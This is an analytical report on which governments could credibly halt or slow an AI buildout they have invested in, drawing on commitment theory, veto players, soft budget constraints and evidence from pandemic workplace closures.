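# Which governments can credibly halt or slow an AI buildout they have invested in

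## What it means for a state to stop an industry it has backed

The AI buildout is the construction of data centres, chips and power supply for artificial intelligence (AI), and the training of increasingly powerful models. Governments promote it, help pay for it and use what it produces. Since the summer of 2026 they have also faced requests to prepare for slowing it down. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all develop leading models, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

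Governments have closed factories, rationed electricity and banned reactors. These cases offer evidence on whether a government could use such tools on an industry it has backed, and whether anyone should believe a promise to do so. Interpreting them first requires distinguishing the several things people mean by "stop".

### What the buildout consists of, and where a government can act

An AI data centre is a warehouse packed with specialised chips. The largest use as much power as a small city and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI. Developers use the chips for training, in which they run vast amounts of data through a model to set its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and for inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests. Compute is the computing capacity for both. Frontier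 AI means the most capable models at a given time.

The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, about double the year before, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of that money will go to things other than AI.

A government can intervene in an AI buildout at several points, some much stronger than others. The first is land and building permits, which matter mainly because they control how soon a project can go ahead. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the model, a one-year delay cost an American site about $550 million of a total near $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity cost it $441 million, and losing the usual state tax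 breaks cost it $338 million. By the paper's own account, the model rests on public data and contestable assumptions, but the ordering suggests that an official who can delay a project has more leverage than one who can only make it more expensive.

Control over grid connections gives a government strong but incomplete power to stop AI construction. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, and a utility or regulator can decline to supply a new site. But builders can then install gas turbines on their own land. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee has roughly 460 megawatts of them. A government that relied on the grid alone would soon have to control turbines and gas supply as well.

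Chips are the tightest bottleneck in an AI buildout. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) catalogue the possible measures and grade how ready each is. They judge that no new technology is needed to track shipments through manufacturers, or to shut a chip factory in a way that outsiders can confirm from satellite images and power use. Chips that report their own location do not yet exist, even as working prototypes.

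Cutting off finance is probably a weak way for a state to stop a buildout. It can withdraw loans and tax breaks, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that subsidies have to be very large to change much, and the biggest builders have plenty of money of their own. Delay is again more effective, because a developer that has borrowed in advance pays interest while the project waits, and its lenders may pull out.

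Finally, a government can regulate the models themselves, by capping the compute a developer may use for a training run or by controlling release. The United States controlled release in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls.

### Four acts that pass for one

Refusing new projects is a moratorium: a halt on new approvals or construction, which may leave existing plants running. It is cheap, since nobody has spent much yet, and it is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the typical time from approval to running chips at 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. An American ban on approvals would therefore leave sites that got their approval the day before still opening two years later. (The German figure is a warning of another kind. Long queues slow building there without any decision to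 slow it, and they are poor evidence that Berlin could stop it by choice.)

A moratorium can also stop construction at sites already under way, where builders have spent an amount that depends on when the order comes. Computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the capital cost of a data centre, and the chips typically arrive at the end, so a builder stopped halfway has spent the smaller share. The same order a month before opening would strand nearly all of the investment.

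Restricting existing plants costs far more than delaying new ones. A government can order a halt, which stops an activity for a set time or for good, or a throttle, which caps or slows it without ending it. In the same model, a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a three-month shutdown costs more in revenue than a year's delay costs a site that has not opened. Owners also replace their chips every three to six years, so a year of idleness uses up between a sixth and a third of the working life of the site's most expensive equipment.

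A state can ban an activity without closing the data centres where it takes place. In the regime Barnett describes, states prohibit training runs above a compute threshold but let companies keep serving customers with existing models. This is possible because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while the finished model can run on a few. Such a ban is also the least painful way to stop AI progress, since the data centres keep earning revenue.

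A state can take any one of these steps without taking the others. A moratorium on data centres would not stop training on chips already installed, and a training ban would let construction continue, though fewer people might want to pay for it.

In the current debate, the word "pacing" blurs the difference between halts and throttles. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" while asking for legislation to govern the pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the word for both. Its first option is a halt, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all of their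 compute on inference for outside customers. Another option is a severe throttle that reserves 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models stronger.

### How states come to have a stake

An invested state is one that gains from an industry as owner, financier, tax collector, employer's patron or military user. Prestige belongs on the list as well, although it is harder to count. The AI buildout has an example of each:

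- **Owner.** In the United Arab Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI sites first.
- **Lender or subsidiser.** China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014.
- **Beneficiary of tax and growth.** Investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells came to 2.5 per cent of American output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its earlier average, by the reckoning of Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*.
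- **Military user.** Armed forces that run their models on home soil do not depend on a foreign provider who could cut them off in a crisis.
- **Prestige.** "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

A state is usually invested in several of these ways at once, and their effects on its willingness and ability to stop the industry can conflict. Ownership, for example, gives a government more to lose from a stop but also a shorter chain of command for ordering one. Emirati officials who can tell a utility to speed up a grid connection can presumably tell it to cut one. In the United States, a connection involves several utilities, regional grid operators, regulators, landowners and local governments. Many of them can slow a project, but few could stop the industry.

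### Being obeyed and being believed

State capacity is a government's ability to get its decisions carried out, including getting companies to obey an order now. It differs from credibility, which is whether others can rely on the order lasting. Anthropic complied with the suspension of its models, which is evidence of capacity. Access came back within weeks, so the episode offers little evidence that Washington would keep a stop in place for years.

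The same gap explains an apparent disagreement among people who want governments to be able to stop AI development. The AI Futures Project holds that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with essentially no further preparation. Barnett and colleagues conclude that most plans for a halt rely on technology that is not ready. Both can be right, because the US government can already send auditors into a few companies on its own territory, while most of the missing technology is for proving to China that no secret training run is under way somewhere else.

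Rival states are one of two audiences a government has to convince. A state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so Barnett expects sustained restraint of almost any kind to need international verification, meaning some way for each side to check on the other. A government that really has registered all its chips must still show its rivals that no large stock remains hidden, including at military sites it would rather not open. American and Chinese leaders agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for talking about AI risks. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

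A government must also convince its own firms and their investors that a stop will last. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would lose ground to less cautious competitors, and that companies want a neutral party to verify the slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A company that obeys an order but expects it to lapse will use the time to prepare to resume. For example, developers could stockpile data during a pause for training runs they mean to start afterwards, according to the AI Futures Project. Investors who expect a reversal will keep paying for land and turbines, and pressure to end the stop will build even while firms formally comply.

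A measure that convinces one audience may not convince the other. Foreign inspectors at a chip factory would reassure a rival government, but a venture capitalist who expects the next president to abandon the treaty would keep investing. Both audiences have the same underlying reason to doubt a government's promise to stop, which economists call time inconsistency. The plan that is best today may no longer be best when it is time to carry it out.

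### Five facts about every case

Comparing a factory closure with a reactor ban takes the same questions for both. Five facts about each case do most of the work.

1. Did the activity stop? The text of an order is not evidence of this. Output, power use and shipments are.
2. How fast did it stop, counting from the order? An industry that needs two years to wind down gives its friends two years to change the government's mind.
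3. Whom did the government exempt? Exemptions reveal what it was unwilling to give up. For AI the obvious candidates are military data centres.
4. How long did the stop hold? Weeks and decades test different things. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as on chips.
5. What ended it? A stop that ended because it had done its job, or on a date set in advance, says something different about a government than one that ended because of a lawsuit, a shortage or an election.

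### Why no past case matches

The most important difference is that models are software. A government can seal and guard a reactor, but the weights of the leading openly available models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips. Nobody can prove to an outsider that every copy is gone, so a halt can prevent new models but cannot reliably remove existing ones.

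A fixed cap on training compute also becomes less effective over time, because better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, according to estimates that Barnett collects. Even at the bottom of that range, a developer training at the cap would after two years reach a level of ability that takes nine times as much compute today. A cap on steel output does not weaken in this way, because it limits the product itself.

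Barnett argues that dependence on AI also makes restraint harder. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, restraint would cause more visible harm, and investors have already bet large sums on continued progress. Other industries have become hard to close in this way, but few have grown so fast while a military rival was building the same thing.

AI is in some ways easier to stop than other industries. Most AI computing power is in a small number of very large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a few factories supply the chips, whereas a government that closes restaurants in a pandemic has to enforce the order on every street. The historical record is therefore a better guide to halting construction, chip production or power supply than to halting the use of existing models.

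The record is also limited to stops that some government thought worth attempting. It omits industries so well protected that no minister tried to stop them, so the success rate among known cases probably overstates governments' ability to stop the industries they value most.

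## Why promises to stop are hard to believe

A government can sincerely announce a three-year halt on new data centres and then want to lift it after one year, even though its aims and information haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave economists the standard explanation. They imagined a government whose goals everyone agrees on, which knows exactly what its policies will do, and which in each period picks the policy that is best from then on. They showed that such a government usually does worse, by its own measure, than one that follows a suitable fixed rule.

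People act today on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government decides, they have already acted, so a government looking for the best next step has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice influenced them.

The simplest version has two periods. The government sets policy $\pi_1$ and then $\pi_2$, while firms and households make decisions $x_1$ and then $x_2$. Society wants $S(x_1,x_2,\pi_1,\pi_2)$ to be as large as possible. People look ahead, so $x_1$ depends on both policies: $x_1=X_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Later decisions also depend on earlier ones: $x_2=X_2(x_1,\pi_1,\pi_2)$. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one, given what people have already done and given that later governments will choose in the same way. By the second period $x_1$ is a fact, so a consistent government picks $\pi_2$ to satisfy

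$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan as seen from the start has one more term on the left:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

The first factor is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behaviour, and the bracket is how much today's behaviour matters. The two plans agree only if one of these is zero. Otherwise the best plan is time-inconsistent, meaning the government will want to abandon it halfway.

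"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build houses there, but once houses are built, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and army engineers then put up the levees. A law against building houses there would prevent this, but announcing that there will be no levees would not, because people wouldn't believe it.

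The same thing can happen to a halt on data centres. If developers doubt that it will last and keep their sites, officials at the first review will find buildings that need only a permit to open, and issuing the permits will look sensible.

Replacing the ministers would not help much. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even among identical households, with no greedy despot or divided society to blame. They recommended rules simple enough that everyone notices a breach, and procedures that make those rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

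Kydland and Prescott's remedy, a two-year delay before policy changes take effect, would protect an AI halt from quick repeal, but it would also allow two more years of construction before the halt began. They made an exception for emergencies, and an AI halt would quite likely begin as an emergency measure. But a government that can declare an emergency to stop construction can probably also declare the emergency over.

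### A halt in numbers

Suppose that running an industry is worth 10 units a year to a state, counting tax, growth, military use and anything else it values. In a crisis year, stopping the industry avoids harm worth 14. In the second year a halt avoids only 7, and in the third 3.5, because the danger has eased or because people have started to forget it. (The figures are invented.)

In the crisis year the government gives up 10 to avoid 14, so it gains 4 by ordering the halt. In the second year it would be giving up 10 to avoid only 7, so it would gain 3 by restarting. In the third year it would gain 6.5 by restarting. The halt therefore lasts only if restarting carries an expected penalty of at least 3 in the second year and 6.5 in the third. The penalty can be anything the government wants to avoid, such as retaliation by a rival, defeat in court or a lost election.

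A penalty deters only if somebody notices the breach. If a secret restart has a one-in-two chance of detection, the expected penalty is half the actual one, which must therefore reach 6 in the second year and 13 in the third. A state that lets inspectors in can therefore make a credible promise with a smaller penalty. These figures apply if the penalty is imposed again in every year the industry runs. A single penalty at the restart would have to outweigh the gains from both years, which means 9.5 with certain detection and 19 with a one-in-two chance.

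So far, the government has only changed its mind for good reason, since a one-year halt leaves it 4 ahead and a three-year halt would leave it 5.5 worse off than no halt. Time inconsistency arises when someone else acts on the promise. Suppose a rival will irrevocably cancel a project of its own, but only if it believes the halt will last three years, and the cancellation is worth 12 to the government. The three-year halt is now worth 6.5 overall, which beats 4, so the government would like to promise it. Once the rival has cancelled, however, the government keeps the 12 whatever it does, and it gains exactly as much from restarting early as before. The rival can foresee this, so it does not cancel, and the government ends up with 4. A government may therefore want to face a penalty for restarting early, because a large enough one would make its promise believable and leave it 2.5 better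 off, without ever being imposed.

Suppose the industry's value grows by half each year, even while it stands idle, because better methods raise what it could earn. The penalty must then reach 8 in the second year and 19 in the third, or 16 and 38 at even odds. Growth also makes the promise less attractive. A government would want to bind itself for three years only if the rival's cancellation were worth more than 27, compared with 9.5 when the industry's value is constant.

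| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by stopping | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| **Constant industry:** value of running it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Penalty needed, certain detection | 0 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Penalty needed, one-in-two detection | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| **Industry growing by half a year:** value of running it | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Penalty needed, certain detection | 0 | 8 | 19 |
| Penalty needed, one-in-two detection | 0 | 16 | 38 |
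| **Industry shrinking by 30 per cent a year:** value of running it | 10 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Penalty needed, certain detection | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Penalty needed, one-in-two detection | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

A halt needs almost no enforcement in an industry whose capacity shrinks while it is shut, as engineers leave and facilities decay. AI is probably closer to an industry whose capacity grows during a halt, because although old chips lose value, each year's methods get more out of any chip.

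The most questionable assumption is the falling harm in the first row. It fits a pandemic or a fuel shortage better than a technology that may become more dangerous as it improves. If the harm avoided stayed at 14 while the industry grew by half each year, the penalties needed would be only 1 and 8.5.

### Why a strong ruler's word is weak

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies rulers who needed a penalty for breaking their promises. The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England wanted to borrow, but lenders did not trust them. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal. The Crown later cut the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority and repaid the loan only in 1628. The king could change a loan's terms after agreeing to them, and creditors had little recourse,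 because he could dismiss judges, issue proclamations with much of the force of law, and win on appeal in the Star Chamber, a court he controlled.

North and Weingast distinguish two ways to make a ruler's promises believable. He can build a reputation for keeping them, or others can constrain him so that he can't break them. They say that reputation has very seldom been enough. A ruler protects his reputation so that he can borrow again later, but he stops caring about future loans when he is fighting for survival. Rulers therefore break their promises mostly during major wars. For an AI halt, the equivalent would be a report that a rival is about to pull ahead, which is just when the promise matters most.

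After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, while interest on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 6–8 per cent by the end of the decade and 3 per cent in the 1730s. Parliament had removed two kings, so its threat to enforce the new rules was credible. It also agreed to vote the Crown enough tax, which took away much of the reason to default. In the numerical example, the threat corresponds to a higher penalty, and the tax money to a gain from breaking the promise of less than 10.

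North and Weingast admit that they cannot prove the counterfactual. They write that English common law and a strong economy might eventually have disciplined the Stuarts anyway, and the surge in borrowing also coincided with an expensive war against France.

A bigger problem is that Parliament represented wealth holders and enforced a promise to leave their wealth alone. Weingast argues more generally in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* that thriving markets need a state whose institutions commit it to honouring economic rights. An order to shut data centres interferes with those rights. A constraint strengthens a promise only when the people who hold the veto want the promise kept, so a legislature full of people with money in the industry would make a government more believable when it promised not to halt anything, and less believable when it promised to keep a halt going.

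### Who has to agree

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) develops a general theory of this kind of constraint. A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Some are established by the constitution, like the American president, House and Senate, and others are parties in a governing coalition. Large changes become impossible when veto players are numerous, disagree widely with one another and are each internally united. Tsebelis calls this policy stability and expects it in the United States and Italy. Britain and Greece each have a single veto player, so they can change policy often but don't have to.

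Having many veto players makes it hard to change whatever policy is already in place. Tsebelis uses the example of budget deficits, which many veto players keep high in a country used to high ones, such as Italy, and low in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. Many veto players would likewise make it hard to stop an AI buildout already under way, or to reverse a halt if one ever passed.

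Bodies that can block a law can preserve whatever happens if nobody agrees on anything. Usually that is the existing policy, but an expiry date changes it, so it matters a great deal whether a government writes one into a halt. Suppose three bodies must approve any law. If the halt has no end date, its supporters need to hold only one of the three to keep it in force. If it expires after a year, they must win all three every year to renew it, and its opponents need only one to end it. Yet governments often have to accept an expiry date to get a halt passed.

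In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (2010), Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein dispute the idea that states must choose between being reliable and being adaptable. They find no sign of this trade-off across countries, and they describe Chile as both more credible than Argentina and better at adjusting when a policy fails. They explain this by treating politics as a repeated game. Where many players share power, each can expect to have a say later and has less reason to take what it can now. A group that expects to lose power has more reason to lock in its preferences while it can, for example through the constitution, an international agreement with heavy exit penalties or a body that is hard to overrule. A government that expects to lose the next election might therefore entrench a halt most firmly.

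Veto players can also be abolished, as Denmark's upper house was. According to Ganghof and Eppner (2016), restrictive veto institutions are more likely to be weakened or abolished unless the same political forces consistently control both the institution and the government. If a halt is protected only by a chamber that refuses to lift it, the government could have a reason to abolish that chamber.

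### Money already spent

A state that finances an industry has another reason to doubt its own resolve. The economist János Kornai noticed that firms in socialist economies ignored their losses because they expected the state to cover them, and called this the soft budget constraint. Most explanations were political, such as governments' fear of unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, found that budget constraints can be soft even when the lender cares only about profit.

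In their model, a bank lends one unit of capital to a project whose quality it cannot judge in advance. A good project pays off after one period. A poor one pays nothing by then and needs a second unit, after which the bank can recover, for example, 1.3. The bank would not knowingly lend two units to get 1.3 back, but by the end of the first period the first unit is gone whatever it does. It lends the second unit because that reduces its total loss from 1 to 0.7. Owners of poor projects expect this and apply for loans. They would not have applied if the bank could have committed to refusing the second unit.

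Splitting the money between two banks can make the threat to stop credible. The first bank has nothing left for the second period, so another lender must step in, and that lender cannot see how well the first has supervised the project. Because the first bank has to share the proceeds, it supervises less, and the recoverable sum falls to, say, 0.9. Finishing the project no longer pays, so entrepreneurs with poor projects do not apply for loans. However, split lending also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off.

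For a state that owns or finances data centres, keeping a promise to halt means refusing to spend the money still needed to finish or run them. Because the chips come last, a half-built site still needs most of its total cost, while a running site needs little more than electricity and staff. The temptation to keep spending should therefore be strongest after the equipment has arrived.

The model applies only to projects that their backers regret. A government that still thinks its data centres are a good investment will also keep paying for them, and from outside the two cases look the same. A sign of regret is that a government continues old projects while refusing to start similar new ones.

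### Punishment at home

Leaders can also face penalties from their own public. James Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states confront each other, and each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down is punished at home, and the punishment grows the longer the confrontation lasts. An opponent who sees this has reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon suggested that democracies send more believable signals than autocracies because voters can punish leaders who back down.

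Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that most autocrats can also be punished at home for backing down. She named three conditions: domestic groups must be able and willing to act together against the leader, they must disapprove of backing down, and outsiders must be able to see that punishment is possible. A ruling party whose senior members can remove the leader may meet all three, but a personal ruler who has filled every post with relatives and clients does not. When she tested the idea on international disputes, democracies were not significantly better at signalling resolve than most kinds of autocracy.

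Audience cost theory applies less well to an AI halt than to a military crisis. Backing down in a military crisis is easy to see, but a halt can erode through exemptions that few people notice. The theory also requires the audience to dislike the reversal, and in a state that has invested in AI, many people would welcome it, including employees, shareholders and town councils that depend on the tax revenue. Lifting the halt might then win a leader support, making the audience cost negative. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that even in military crises leaders mostly avoid clear threats, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said.

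### Deciding and carrying out

The promises discussed so far come from governments whose orders take effect. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power that people tend to confuse. Despotic power is what a state elite can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to carry out decisions across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but struggled to reach anyone out of his sight. A modern democracy can tax income at source and enforce a decision nearly anywhere within a day, but its politicians cannot simply seize their opponents' property.

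Crossing the two powers gives four ideal types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Rome | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany |

Mann's bureaucratic states can control individuals and weak groups but have little power over dominant ones. A democracy can make millions of people file tax returns and still struggle to impose a loss on its largest companies. A halt on AI would probably be hard to impose for this reason, because AI's owners include some of the richest firms in the world.

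Michael Mann judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural reach for their despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He was openly tentative about industrial societies, though. A single score per country also hides differences between sectors, since a government may supervise its banks closely and its construction sites hardly at all.

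### What each kind of state should do

Put together, the theories yield three predictions that the historical cases can test.

| Kind of state | How a stop should begin | How long it should last | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, with a strong administration | Fast, soon after leaders decide | As long as leaders find it useful, with abrupt restarts | A stop that outlives the leaders' interest in it |
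| Constrained, with a strong administration | Slowly, after bargaining with veto players | Long, if the stop is in a law that is hard to repeal | Quick repeal once the crisis has passed |
| Weak administration | On paper, with little change in output | Not at all, in practice | A real fall in output that officials brought about |

The theories imply different things about Britain. If Tsebelis is right, Britain should be able to stop quickly and restart just as easily, because it has only one veto player. For Mann, it is a bureaucratic state, which is weak against dominant groups no matter how few votes a law needs. The theories also have different implications for state ownership. The short chain of command to a state-owned firm should make a stop faster, but the soft budget constraint suggests that the money will also come back sooner.

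The prediction for constrained states has the most serious weakness, because veto players may block the stop itself. The only stops on record in these states would then be ones that nearly everyone already wanted, which would last with or without a law to protect them. A long moratorium is good evidence of entrenchment only if the law held after opinion turned against it. A test of the prediction also has to count failed attempts to stop.

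Constrained states can also act quickly if legislators have already granted emergency powers, as many had before the pandemic closures of 2020. The executive can then issue an order without anyone else's consent, and can usually end it the same way. The legal instrument may predict how long a stop lasts better than the type of state does, because decrees are quick to issue and easy to reverse, while statutes take longer to pass but last longer in any country that takes them seriously.

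Autocrats can limit their own ability to break a promise. Hilton Root, a historian of old-regime France, argued that its kings borrowed through corporate bodies such as guilds and companies of officeholders because these could resist a default together in a way single lenders could not. A modern autocrat could sign a treaty with heavy penalties for leaving, admit foreign inspectors or dismantle the plant, which in the numerical example turns a growing industry into a shrinking one. Several East Asian economies attracted heavy investment under strong states, so investors sometimes believe rulers whom no parliament restrains. If Weeks is right, the important distinction is whether an autocracy's elites can remove the leader, and stops should last longer where they can than under one-person rule.

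The prediction about weak administrations may fit AI less well than older industries, because AI sites are so few that one utility and a few dozen police might be enough to close them. But a weak administration would still lack the means to prove to others that nothing was running elsewhere.

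## Pandemic shutdowns: who closed factories, and who was exempted

In March 2020 governments on every continent ordered workplaces to close, most of them within about two weeks of one another. So many states had never before stopped so much economic activity at once. Researchers have since compared the orders across more than a hundred countries, but they looked mostly at shops, schools and streets. Closing hairdressers reveals little about how a government would treat an industry it has funded, so the statistics need to be read alongside cases in Italy, the United States and China where someone powerful wanted a factory kept open.

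### What the Oxford index counts

Nearly all the statistical work relies on the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which Hale, Angrist and colleagues described in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies* (2021). Volunteers read official announcements and news reports from more than 180 countries and scored each country daily on each kind of policy. For workplace closure, 0 means that the government has no measures, 1 that it only recommends closure or it changes how people work, 2 that it closes some sectors, and 3 that it requires all but essential workplaces to close.

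The tracker's best-known product is the stringency index, the average of nine scores. Eight cover closures and limits on movement, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, give the formula that first converts each score to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$I = 100\,\frac{v-0.5\,(F-f)}{N}$$

Here $v$ is the day's score and $N$ the highest score possible. $F$ is 1 if the indicator distinguishes nationwide measures from regional ones, and $f$ is 1 if the measure is nationwide, so a regional measure loses half a point. (A score of zero stays zero.)

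A government that closes some sectors nationwide scores $100 \times 2/3$, or 66.7, on the workplace component of the index. Closing everything except essential workplaces raises that score to 100. Because workplaces are only one of nine components, this large step adds just 3.7 points to the overall index. A government that scored the maximum on the other eight components but left every factory, office and shop open would still score 88.9.

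The coding rules widen the gap between the index and what happened in factories. Coders recorded the official policy even when many people were still going to work. They left out voluntary closures, such as those of General Motors, Ford and Fiat Chrysler, which shut their North American plants in March 2020 under pressure from their union, days before Michigan ordered non-essential businesses to close. The guidance lists groceries and plumbers among businesses usually considered essential, and cinemas and nightclubs among those that are not, but factories appear on neither list. When a government published an unusually long list of essential businesses, coders used their judgement and wrote a note.

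Large countries pose another problem, because coders record the strictest policy in force anywhere in the country and mark it as regional. France and Britain also got the same score for their stay-at-home orders in spring 2020, although only the French had to fill in a form before leaving the house.

The index is a good record of what governments ordered, so it is useful for studying how quickly they acted and how much they copied each other, but it is a poor guide to whether industry stopped. Italy scored above 90 for most of April 2020, while more than 100,000 Italian firms were notifying the authorities that they intended to keep operating.

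### Copying the neighbours

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tracked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020, counting a measure only when it covered the whole country. Four of the five measures it plotted, including school and workplace closures, spread to almost 80 per cent of members within two weeks.

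An event-history model estimates how each factor changes the rate at which countries without a measure adopt it. In this model, each earlier adoption in the same region raised the rate by 32 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 54 per cent). A country's own deaths were a poor predictor of adoption. Hale and colleagues likewise found that, across 183 countries, most governments tightened restrictions sharply before their tenth recorded death, and many before their tenth recorded case.

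More democratic countries adopted pandemic restrictions more slowly. Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered the adoption rate by about 6 per cent, though the estimate was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048). Sebhatu and colleagues call the difference slight, but if the effect compounds with each point, a country nine points more democratic (one standard deviation in this group) would adopt at a rate about 43 per cent lower. The delay came mainly in closing schools and workplaces. More democratic countries also responded more strongly to what their neighbours did.

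Two things complicate these results. A virus tends to reach neighbouring countries at about the same time, so their similar responses can look like imitation, although the findings held after controlling for the date the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The data also include only nationwide orders, so a federation whose regions closed businesses appears to have acted late or not at all. American governors, for example, shut most of the country's businesses without any national order. Most of the federations in the sample are strong democracies, so some of the apparent slowness of democracies may be due to federalism.

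Studies that include more autocracies find a smaller effect of regime type on how quickly governments acted. Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023) reviewed 94 articles from the first two years of the pandemic in *COVID-19 and democracy*. A study of 152 countries found that democracy did not predict speed, and another, of 168 countries, found that regime type made no major difference to how soon governments confined people to their homes. A third, of 125 countries, found that non-democracies were stricter before their first case, but that democracies caught up within a week of theirs. If regime type affected speed at all, the difference was a matter of days, which is important in an epidemic that doubles twice a week but hardly matters for a data centre that takes two years to build.

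The closures were also short. Hale and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of countries had relaxed their workplace rules by the end of 2020, but 40 per cent of all countries had tightened them again at some point. Governments returned to closures when infections rose, which suggests that they may be able to reimpose a halt after lifting it.

### Stricter rules, smaller falls in movement

*Disease and democracy* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2023) compared lockdown rules with people's movements in more than 130 countries. Autocracies imposed stricter rules and did more contact tracing, but the paper found no evidence that they reduced travel more effectively than democracies, and some evidence that they did so less effectively.

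These estimates come from their first analysis, which covered 111 countries up to late April 2020. They measured movement with phone location data that Google published by type of place, and compared each country with itself over time to cancel out permanent differences between countries. As infections rose, strictness rose about 17 per cent more steeply in autocracies than in democracies, but the same increase in strictness reduced movement about 20 per cent less. A ten-point rise in the index went with a fall in movement of almost 5 per cent in democracies and almost 4 per cent in autocracies.

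The study also tested state capacity, measured as the armed forces' share of the labour force. Where that share was larger, movement fell more under equally strict rules. The effect was strong for parks, shops and entertainment, and statistically indistinguishable from zero for trips to groceries, pharmacies and workplaces. Soldiers and police can clear a park, but whether a factory opens depends on its owner and on what the owner has agreed with the government. The measure is crude, since a large conscript army is weak evidence of infrastructural power in Mann's sense.

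The researchers warned in a VoxEU column that their correlations cannot be read as causal. People who stay at home because a free press has frightened them look the same in the data as people who obey. Day labourers who lose their income when they stay in may go out under any regime. In separate tests, people in more individualistic countries reduced their movement less at the same strictness. Those countries tend to be democracies, so culture and politics have opposing effects on movement. The phone data cover only users who had location history switched on, and Google published nothing for China, whose lockdowns were the most famous. China could therefore influence the finding that autocracies are stricter, but not the finding about movement.

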